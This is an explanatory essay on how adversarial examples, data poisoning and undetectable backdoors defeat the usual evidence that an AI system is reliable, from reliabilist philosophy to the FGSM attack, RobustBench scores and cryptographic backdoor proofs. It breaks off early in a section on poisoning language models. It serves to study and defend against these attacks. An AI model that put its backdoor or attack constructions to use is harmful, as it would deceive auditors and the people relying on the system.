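# How adversarial attacks undermine the evidence that an AI system is reliable

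## What reliability indicators are, and what an adversary changes

People deciding whether to rely on an AI system can seldom check its answers one by one, so they use reliability indicators. A reliability indicator is a method, metric, practice or record that counts as evidence that a system usually gives correct outputs. Examples include accuracy on test data, scores under difficult conditions, and years of operation without trouble. An adversary is a person or system that chooses inputs, data or conditions to cause a failure or create a false impression of reliability. Most indicators work less well when an adversary causes errors deliberately than when errors happen by chance.

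An old bank fraud shows the problem on a small scale. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes the cash machines of one of Britain's largest banks, which had to keep paying out limited sums at night while the central computer was busy with other work. The bank therefore stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, along with the account number. The machine decrypted the PIN, compared it with what the customer typed, and took the money from that account. This check would work for any number of honest customers, whether they typed the right PIN or a wrong one. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number, so a thief with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the victim's money. He taught other thieves the trick, at least two criminal trials followed, and the bank moved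 to fully online processing.

Neural networks that recognise patterns have a similar weakness. Anderson (2023), summing up his later research, wrote that an adversary can usually find inputs that look the same to people but very different to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A test set of ordinary photographs will contain few such inputs, if any, unless somebody adds them.

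### Justification without looking inside

Process reliabilism, a theory of justification that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, gives one answer to the question of when a person is justified in believing the output of a machine whose workings nobody can follow. It holds that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The believer need not be able to explain the process. Goldman illustrates reliability with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more probable, but a good cup that an unreliable machine produced by luck does not.

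In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) extended reliabilism to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. A simulation runs through more steps than any person could inspect, so justification can't depend on inspecting them. They argue instead that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. They ask for more than Goldman did in one respect. For a traditional reliabilist, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to show that it is. Durán and Formanek also want reasons to believe the simulation is reliable, and they want the methods that supply those reasons to be reliable too. For example, a simulation that starts from random positions is of little use if its random-number generator isn't random. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reliable methods ends. An attacker who wants to mislead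 the researcher can target any link in it.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons, one of which is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly computes the mathematical model behind it, and validation checks that the model matches the real world closely enough for its intended use. In machine learning, validation usually means running the trained model on labelled examples it did not see in training. The accuracy figure developers quote is the share of these examples the model gets right.

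Another source is robustness analysis, by which Durán and Formanek mean the search for results on which differently built models agree. They give the example of two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic, one following individual Italians and the other following whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, so the timing is probably not an artefact of how either model was built. They differed on its size, with the share of people affected 5 to 10 percent larger in the population model, which assumed that people mix evenly. Engineers who test the robustness of an AI system instead alter that one system's inputs or working conditions (noise, bad lighting, a different hospital, a deliberate attack) and measure how far its performance drops. Agreement between two models doesn't show that either would pass such a test, because both could fail on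 the same altered input.

The remaining sources are a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. The history is about techniques more than single systems. Methods that worked stay in use, and a new simulation gains credibility from the ones it uses. A track record is narrower, covering only one system's successes and failures in use. Experts contribute by choosing the assumptions and by knowing what range of results would be plausible. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, and they rank verification and validation higher because these have a mathematical basis. In climate science, however, where validation data are scarce, they give experts more weight.

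Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account from simulations to algorithms in general, focusing on machine learning, and sorts the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates, benchmarking, tolerance to a change of domain, and how developers collect and curate data. The second is scientific practice, which covers the expertise that goes into a system and how well its concepts fit established theory. The third is social scrutiny through debate, replication and testing by other people, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability.

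Durán uses a notorious case to show that technical performance is not enough by itself. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on some 1,850 identity photographs to tell people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. It reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.954. (Durán reads this as about 95 percent of faces classified correctly, but it is actually the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen "criminal" face above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, as one would expect if the original result did not come from memorising the data. The system looked sound by the usual technical standards. Durán objects that criminality depends on law and social circumstance, and that a high score gives nobody grounds to infer it from the distance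 between a person's eyes.

Social scrutiny worked better in the case of BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that draws on biomedical data and research papers. The system suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could make some patients, especially those with weak immune systems, vulnerable to other viral infections, and the team that had used BenevolentAI accepted this limit on the drug's use. Durán thinks this exchange helps justify belief in the output because it established which patients the output applies to.

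No indicator is decisive in this framework. Durán treats each as a matter of degree, carrying more weight in some settings than in others, and as provisional, since new methods can displace old ones. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) likewise say in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that an indicator that once seemed compelling can become less convincing as new evidence or standards emerge.

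Durán has given two accounts of what "usually right" means. His earlier unpublished manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, described the theory as frequentist, so that reliability is how often the system is right. In the 2025 chapter he prefers propensity, a disposition to give good results over an appropriate range of cases if and when they occur. Ferrario and colleagues take no side, and Durán thinks the difference is harmless for his purposes, but it seems to matter a great deal when there is an adversary. A frequency counts only cases that have already come up, while a propensity also covers untried cases, which are the ones an attacker looks for. Whether a system is reliable then depends heavily on what counts as the "appropriate range", since it can be reliable over the inputs that ordinary users send and unreliable over those that an attacker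 would pick. Philosophers can disagree about whether trust in such a system is still justified.

### Accidental failure and chosen failure

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, raise an objection to computational reliabilism. Suppose a medical AI agrees with human oncologists nearly all the time but then declares one patient with cancer healthy. The system is still reliable by computational reliabilism's definition. They ask whether physicians are still entitled to rely on it, and leave the question open. The objection is already troubling when the mistake happens by chance, and it becomes more serious if an adversary can cause the mistake at will.

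Durán's usual example of unreliable software is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the program thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to catch software failures. This was negligent, but nobody was trying to cause the overdoses. Anderson and Needham would call this a case of Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. They study cryptographic protocols, in which computers identify each other by exchanging two to five messages and an opponent can alter those messages at will. They compare designing these protocols to programming "Satan's computer", which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier adds that engineers have plenty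 of research to draw on when they build for Murphy's computer, but that security is an entirely different problem.

Suppose a system errs on one input in ten thousand. If inputs arrive at random, its users see about one error in ten thousand uses. But an attacker who has found one of the bad inputs and can submit it repeatedly gets an error every time. The published accuracy of 99.99 percent is still correct for inputs drawn the way the testers drew theirs, but it doesn't measure how hard the bad inputs are to find.

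Independent checks also lose some of their value against an attacker. Durán and Pozzi count it as a strength of the framework that indicators come from separate sources, so that validation, for instance, does not depend on scientific debate. This independence helps against accidental faults. If three independent checks each miss a given fault one time in ten, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But an attacker who knows the three checks can search for a fault that passes all of them, so their miss rates can no longer be multiplied.

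Attacks also have different causes from other failures. *Schneider on Security* contrasts them with component failures, whose rates are beyond human control; operator errors, which vary with training; and design errors, which depend on a system's size and complexity relative to its developers' expertise. Only attacks depend on incentives, so a low rate of past attacks may mean only that the system was not yet worth attacking.

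Experts can take years to find a flaw that an attacker could exploit. In the early 1980s Denning and Sacco proposed a three-message protocol for one user, Alice, to send a secret key to another, Bob. Alice signs the key together with the time, then encrypts the signed package so that only Bob can open it. The protocol works when both parties are honest. But the signed part does not contain Bob's name, so Bob can re-encrypt it for a third person and impersonate Alice until the timestamp expires. Anderson and Needham report that nobody noticed the flaw until Martín Abadi found it in 1994.

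Accidents and attacks can arise from the same defects. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of actual security failures came from people opportunistically exploiting design and management blunders. The designers of one prepayment electricity meter protected the value stored on the customer's token but forgot to protect the tariff code. People could then make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost forever. Ordinary careful engineering would have removed that defect. An adversary changes how often and when such a defect matters.

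### The threat model

A claim that a system withstands attack means little unless the reader knows which attack. A threat model describes what the adversary wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. In the cash-machine fraud, the thief wanted money from other people's accounts. He knew that the machine checked the PIN only against the card. He could change the data on his own card but not the bank's records, and he needed access to a card-encoding machine. Whether the design is secure depends on each of these conditions. Without an encoder, he could not have carried out this fraud. Interbank standards newer than the bank's system require the PIN to be tied to the account number, but this would not have stopped him if he had also held the bank's encryption key, because he could have encrypted a matching PIN and account number himself.

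Anderson and Needham assume that their standard opponent, Charlie, owns the network and can modify any message on it. They concede that this may seem extreme, but defend it with the example of satellite television. A chip in each viewer's decoder passed messages to a smartcard, including one that disabled the card if the customer stopped paying. Pirates replaced the chip with one that blocked this message. Others put a personal computer between the decoder and the card. The designers' implicit threat model did not include attacks on equipment in customers' homes. Such attacks cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

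The same four parts differ for a machine-learning system. The adversary may want to cause any error or one particular wrong answer. They may know the model's internal parameters or see only its outputs. They might be able to change a few pixels, put a sticker on a road sign or edit a sentence on a web page, and they are usually limited by the number of queries, computing time or money available to them.

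The part about what the adversary can change has a simple mathematical form. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input from ordinary use and $y$ the right answer. Ordinary accuracy is the probability

$$\Pr[f(x)=y].$$

Now let $A(x)$ be the set of versions of $x$ that the adversary is able to submit, the unaltered $x$ among them, and suppose that none of the permitted changes alters the right answer. Accuracy under attack is then

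$$\Pr[f(x')=y \text{ for every } x' \in A(x)].$$

The second number can never exceed the first, and it can be far lower. It describes the worst case, in which an adversary finds a damaging version whenever one exists. Whether a real attacker finds one depends on their knowledge and budget. A test that uses a weak attacker therefore tends to overstate resistance, so a defence can pass a fixed set of attacks and still fail against one designed for it.

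### Three points of attack

An adversary can interfere with the input at the time of use, with the training data, or with the measurement the indicator is based on.

An attacker can interfere with a model's input without changing the model itself. The attacker submits an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Someone attacking a language model may hide an instruction in a document that the model will read. These attacks undermine validation accuracy and the track record as evidence of reliability, because both are measured on inputs that mostly weren't chosen to cause harm. Robustness testing is meant to fill this gap, but it covers only the attacks included in its threat model.

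Data poisoning, the placing of chosen material in the training data, changes the model itself. It can create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Poisoning again mainly weakens validation, this time because a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one on test examples that do not contain the trigger. It also weakens the protocols for collecting and curating data that Durán lists under technical performance, and it can affect scientific practice. A system such as BenevolentAI gets much of its scientific standing from the literature it takes in. False papers planted in that literature would enter the system through the same channel that is supposed to tie it to established knowledge.

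An attacker can also leave the model and its users' inputs alone and falsify the evidence of reliability. Benchmark scores are the clearest example, but an attacker can also falsify the confidence figures and explanations that accompany a model's answers. The adversary may well be the developer. Durán points out that people can manufacture predictive accuracy fairly easily, by selecting the input data and tuning the model's settings until they get the figure they want. A false figure directly corrupts technical performance as an indicator, and then affects social scrutiny, since outside researchers, buyers and regulators often have little to argue over except the published numbers. Durán and Pozzi worry about what they call the tyranny of the few, the outsized influence of a handful of available indicators when the rest are missing. An adversary who can falsify one of those indicators can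 control most of the assessment.

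## How attacked inputs defeat accuracy on held-out tests

The statistical case for validation on held-out examples, those the model did not see in training, is strong. Suppose the test has $n$ cases, the model gets a share $\hat p$ of them right, and $p$ is the share it would get right over all inputs of the same kind. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

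$$\Pr[\,|\hat p-p|\ge t\,]\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting $n=10{,}000$ and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $t=0.0136$, so measured accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of true accuracy, at 95 percent confidence. The calculation can be done without knowing how the model works, which makes it attractive for opaque systems.

The margin of error on held-out accuracy is valid only if the test cases are drawn independently from some distribution (a rule for how often each kind of input comes up) and nobody has used them to tune the model. Even then, the result covers only future inputs from the same distribution. A hospital can break this condition by accident when it buys a new scanner, while an adversary breaks it on purpose by picking inputs for their effect on the model. Testing on a million cases would shrink the margin to 0.14 percentage points, but the accuracy figure still wouldn't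 cover the attacker's inputs.

### Ordinary risk and adversarial risk

Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs $x$ with their right answers $y$, and let $L(f(x),y)$ be the loss, a number for how wrong the model $f$ is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Ordinary risk is the expected loss:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

Adversarial risk lets an attacker add a change $\delta$ to each input, chosen from a permitted set $S$, and counts the worst result:

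$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

With the simple loss, ordinary risk is one minus ordinary accuracy, and adversarial risk is one minus the accuracy under attack defined in the previous section. In work on images, $S$ usually contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$.

A tester can estimate ordinary risk by averaging over the test set. Computing the maximum in the second formula requires searching every permitted change, which is infeasible for a large network unless someone can supply a proof. Testers therefore run an attack on each test image and count how often it succeeds. Hoeffding's bound also applies to this count, but only for that attack, so apart from sampling error, the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

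Accuracy can be much lower under attack than on ordinary test data. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tested a small network that reads handwritten digits and got 98.63 percent of ordinary test digits right. They then ran two attacks on the same images, each allowed to change a pixel by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single-step attack reduced accuracy to 60.20 percent, and an attack that takes twenty smaller steps reduced it to 32.47 percent. When the limit was raised to 0.30, accuracy fell to 1.72 and 0.41 percent, respectively.

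### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier is the simplest example of how tiny changes to an input can flip an answer. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and chooses an answer by whether the score is above or below zero. Suppose the input is a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the image's score is 3.

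The attacker may change each feature by 0.05, and lowers the features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by $0.05\times0.01=0.0005$. Ten thousand such changes lower it by 5, from 3 to −2, which flips the answer.

If random noise of the same size replaces the attack, each feature goes up or down by 0.05 on a coin toss. Each push still moves the score by 0.0005, but about half go each way, so most of them cancel. The sum of $n$ independent random signs has variance $n$, so its typical size is $\sqrt n$, which here is 100. The noise therefore moves the score by about $0.0005\times100=0.05$. To flip the answer, it would have to move the score sixty times as far in the right direction. By another form of Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is below one in $10^{781}$, so a tester who adds random noise to this input will almost certainly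 never find the failure.

In general, with $n$ features, weights of size $m$ and changes of size $\varepsilon$, the attacker moves the score by $\varepsilon mn$ and noise moves it by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt n$. The ratio is $\sqrt n$, which is 10 for a hundred features, 100 for ten thousand and 1,000 for a million. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy give the formula $\varepsilon mn$ in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and stress that the total effect grows with the number of features even though the limit on each feature's change stays the same.

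The example holds the margin fixed at 3. If the scores of ordinary inputs also grew in proportion to $n$, extra features would give the attacker no advantage, but real data can be closer to the fixed-margin case. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6 percent of ordinary digits. When they moved each pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction, it misclassified 99 percent, although people can still read digits with changes of that size.

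### The first results on images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a tiny change to an image can make a good network mislabel it, which many researchers had assumed would not happen. For a given image, the team searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", though the alterations were hardly visible.

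Their digit experiments show the same gap between chosen and random changes. Two small networks had test errors of about 1.6 percent. Chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced both networks' accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance, caused no errors in either network. Even when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible, the networks classified about half of them correctly.

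The altered images also fooled networks other than the one Szegedy's team had used to make them. When the team made images against one of the two small networks and gave them to the other, the second network got 20.3 percent wrong, but in the opposite direction the figure was only 6.6 percent. Images made against one network also fooled another that had been trained on a separate half of the data. An attacker who cannot inspect a system may therefore be able to build a substitute, attack that, and submit the altered inputs to the real one.

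Goodfellow's team then found a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as if it were linear near the image in question. If $J$ is the loss used in training, the change is

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J),$$

so each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, this single step caused a digit network to misclassify 89.4 percent of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in the wrong answers.

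"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and train the network to label the altered images correctly. This reduced the error rate under the same attack to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2 percent or higher. The noise rarely changed an image in a way that caused errors, so the network learned little from it.

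In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues made this idea an explicit aim in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. According to Hummel's team, they framed training as a contest in which the attacker maximises the loss and the developer chooses parameters that keep this maximum small, and they popularised the many-step attack as the standard attack to defend against. An early edition of the RobustBench leaderboard lists their network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as 87.14 percent on ordinary images and 44.04 percent under attack. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range.

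### How robust the best models are now

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of four attacks, and replace that figure when somebody finds an attack that lowers it. The best entries in their tables, where the newest models date from 2024, are these:

| Image set | Largest change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
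|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The CIFAR-10 leader comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Some lists give a higher figure for a different model, such as the 75.28 percent that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports for MeanSparse. But that is MeanSparse's score under AutoAttack alone, and RobustBench lists it at 73.10 percent.

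RobustBench also includes a network trained in the normal way, without any defence. It scores 94.78 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.00 percent under attack. Its held-out accuracy is 1.1 points higher than the leader's, so anyone who chose between the two on that measure alone would pick the undefended network. That is the wrong choice for any use in which attackers can alter the input.

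Held-out accuracy can also hide the drawbacks of a defence. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The defended models' average loss in ordinary accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the image set and the permitted change to the images. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because no figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points. For a system that is rarely attacked, this loss may outweigh the benefit of the defence.

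A robust-accuracy figure is specific to its permitted set $S$. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), small adversarially trained networks kept about 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but only 11.5 percent at 32/255, scarcely better than guessing among ten classes. Robustness may not carry over to other kinds of change either. Croce and colleagues gave several networks 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network got 74.4 percent right, while three networks with training against small pixel changes got between 22.0 and 38.8 percent. (Across many kinds of corruption taken together, adversarial training does help on average.)

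A larger comparison suggests that the result for fog is not unusual. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published the findings of a Stanford team that evaluated more than 500 vision models on animal photographs, cancer images and satellite pictures. The team measured accuracy on familiar and slightly unfamiliar data, detection of very unfamiliar inputs, calibration, and resistance to attack. Nearly all the changes they made to training improved only one of these. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on a broad range of data, which improved the overall reliability score but slightly reduced ordinary accuracy.

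The benchmark may also understate how well a model withstands attacks. The formula for adversarial risk keeps the right answer $y$ fixed while the image changes, which is fair only if the changed image still shows the same thing. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best model. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. Some had become ambiguous, and others looked like a different animal or vehicle, so that people and the network made the same mistake. Excluding these images raises the model's accuracy under attack from 73.71 to 79.49 percent.

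If people would also correctly label every image that the model labelled correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90 percent. Model accuracy projected from several hundred training runs levels off near the same figure, and Bartoldson's team estimates that reaching it would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Three labellers from the research team are too few to establish this human ceiling firmly, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people. Still, the best model scores about 17 points below that ceiling on a problem that people find easy.

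The choice of attack is also open to dispute. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, used simpler attacks than AutoAttack because AutoAttack pushed nearly every undefended model below 10 percent accuracy, which left little to compare. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack alters images enough to make them easy to detect. That criticism is reasonable if the real system has a detector, but it doesn't make held-out accuracy evidence of reliability under attack, because held-out accuracy is measured without any attack.

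### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as small "pockets" among the possible inputs, which random sampling would rarely hit. Other researchers blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue instead that the networks are too linear. Engineers favour components that are linear over much of their range because they are easier to train. Many small changes to the input then add up, as they do in the linear example.

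"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the vulnerability of neural networks to their linearity. Its main evidence is the success of the fast gradient sign method, since an attack that assumes linearity should work badly on a strongly curved function. Purely linear classifiers are also vulnerable, so depth cannot be the whole cause. In the linear digit classifiers that Szegedy's team tested, a heavier penalty on large weights more than doubled the change needed to defeat them, from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, as expected if the damage is proportional to weight size. The heavier penalty also raised ordinary test error from 7.4 to 20 percent.

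Near-linearity is an incomplete explanation. The twenty-step attack in Hummel's experiment did far more damage than the single-step attack, which suggests that the network's response is substantially nonlinear within the permitted range. Near-linearity also doesn't explain why networks trained on separate data would share weaknesses, unless something leads them to similar weights.

A second account is that the weaknesses come from the data. Training rewards the use of any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that people do not notice or use. An attacker can reverse such a pattern without changing what a person sees. This would explain the shared weaknesses, because two networks can learn the same pattern from separate samples of the same kind of image. It also fits the loss of ordinary accuracy that Bunzel measured, since a network that stops using fragile but useful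 patterns should become somewhat less accurate.

Bartoldson and colleagues also draw support from research on human vision, in which people recognised objects using only part of the range of fine and coarse detail that networks use. They also cite a finding that images made to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people than images made to fool an ordinary one. If adversarial training pushes a network towards the features that people use, an attacker has to alter those features, and people will notice. None of this evidence is conclusive. For instance, the loss of ordinary accuracy could also occur because networks are too small, or have too few training images, to learn to classify both ordinary and attacked images.

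The two accounts are compatible, since linearity describes how faint signals add up and the other account describes where they come from. But they have different implications for testing. If the fragile patterns are really in the data, they are also in the held-out images, and relying on them raises the test score. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) accordingly says that models commonly reach high test accuracy without learning robust features.

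*Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) reviews theorems in which adversarial examples become inevitable as the number of input dimensions grows. The theorems depend on assumptions about the data and the classifier. Higham suggests that image classifiers might avoid this result if natural images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, because the relevant dimension would then be much smaller.

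### From pixels to a stop sign

The attacks so far assume that the attacker can set every pixel exactly. Higham cites a well-known exception, which Ivan Evtimov and colleagues described in 2017. A small amount of graffiti on a stop sign caused an image classifier to classify it as a speed limit sign. The attacker alters the physical object, and the camera's image of it is then the adversarial example.

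Altering a physical sign to fool a classifier is harder than altering an image file. The attacker can change only the sign's surface, not the background. The camera will also photograph the sign from many distances and angles and in changing light, so an alteration of a few percent per pixel could easily be lost. The marks therefore have to be bold enough to survive these changes, which also makes them visible to a road crew. A misread sign does not necessarily cause an accident, because a car may compare several frames or consult a map that records the junction.

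The leaderboards' limits on image changes also exclude visible graffiti. Graffiti changes a few areas a great deal, whereas the CIFAR-10 test lets every colour value change, but by at most 8/255. A model's score of 73.71 percent on that test therefore does not estimate how often it would read a defaced stop sign correctly.

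## How poisoned training data and backdoors pass validation

An attacker who poisons training data makes the developer's own training run create a weakness, so they don't have to find one in the finished model. The attacker supplies examples that pair a trigger with a behaviour. In a set of road-sign photographs, these might be pictures with a small yellow square in one corner, all labelled "speed limit". Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. Learning the pairing reduces errors on the poisoned examples and adds almost no errors on the others, which don't contain the square. A large network can learn both the ordinary task and the pairing, so it ends up with a backdoor. It reads ordinary signs correctly but reads a sign with a yellow square stuck on it as a speed limit sign.

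Validation on ordinary inputs gives no warning. Suppose a share $q$ of test inputs contains the trigger, and the model is right on a share $a_0$ of the inputs without it and $a_1$ of those with it. Its expected score is

$$(1-q)\,a_0+q\,a_1,$$

so the backdoor can lower the score by at most $q$. If the test examples come from the same poisoned collection, the score may not fall at all, because the poisoned test examples carry the attacker's label and the model's answer matches it. A larger test set doesn't change this.

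### The arithmetic of a rare trigger

Suppose the trigger is one particular pattern of 40 bits, about the length of five typed characters, and that test inputs are random. Each input then contains the trigger with probability $2^{-40}$, or one in 1.1 trillion. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent tests contains it is

$$1-(1-2^{-40})^n\approx n\,2^{-40}.$$

An attacker who knows the trigger pattern can activate the backdoor in one try, but a million random tests have only about a one-in-a-million chance of activating it. A 50% chance would take about 760 billion tests, or 24 years at a thousand tests per second.

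Real text is not made of random bits, so how often a real trigger appears depends on its wording. Testers will probably run into a trigger that is a common phrase. They can also do better than random sampling, for example by examining the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The arithmetic therefore shows only that spot checks fail, not that a cleverer search would fail too.

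### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models can contain backdoors that no efficient search can find. The attacker is the company that trains the model. For example, a bank might pay an outside firm for a program to approve or reject loans. The firm delivers an accurate program but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any applicant how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the program approves the loan.

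An honest training procedure produces a classifier $h$, while the dishonest one produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key. Given the key and any input $x$, a third procedure finds a nearby input $x'$ for which $\tilde h(x')$ is the opposite of $\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$ noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. In practice, the meaning of "undetectable" depends on what information the algorithm can access.

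Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that the firm can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier if the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's answer. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would require forging a signature, even for someone who can read the weights. That person might still notice the signature checker, because Goldwasser and her co-authors do not try to hide it.

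A stronger result applies even when testers have the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It covers networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. In one version, the network's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of cosines. The firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing the hidden layer's weights from a slightly different distribution. This distribution is chosen so that adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would be as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which much of modern cryptography depends. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key in this version by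 subtracting one from the other.

The theorem affects claims of adversarial robustness because each altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example. Suppose a training method produces models with no adversarial examples. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, there is a second model that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust one, but that has an adversarial example near every input. An efficient auditor will therefore pass robust and backdoored models at almost the same rate, and can avoid passing any backdoored models only by rejecting nearly all the robust ones.

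### What the proof leaves open about real models

The theorem proves that such backdoors are possible but doesn't establish how common they are. Its strongest form, which covers testers who have the weights, applies to few of the models in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this proof requires a single-layer network whose weights are drawn from a known random distribution. Modern networks have many layers, and their trained weights follow no such distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a practical version for modern networks, but its undetectability is a conjecture.

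In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) narrow this gap with a proof that covers deep networks. The honest and backdoored models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart. But the proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. The backdoor also has a different effect, which is to make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. They add that in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so that backdoor gives its owner no special power even though it is undetectable.

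An outsider who can only poison the data is in a weaker position than the firm in the theorem. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if the attacker's secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender can reconstruct the rule. This is because the model must learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training run and learn it too.

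Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023. When the secret rule was whether the number in a particular position was at least 512, the attacked models applied it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy and the defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both the attacked models and the defenders scored about 50 percent, which is chance. The attacked models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule. The result depends on the defender already having examples that trigger the backdoor, which someone examining a suspect model usually lacks.

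### A few hundred documents

Researchers used to describe a poisoning attack by the percentage of the training data it needed. A language model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so poisoning even 0.1 percent of the data would take 260 million tokens. If attacks always needed the same percentage, larger training sets would make models harder to poison.

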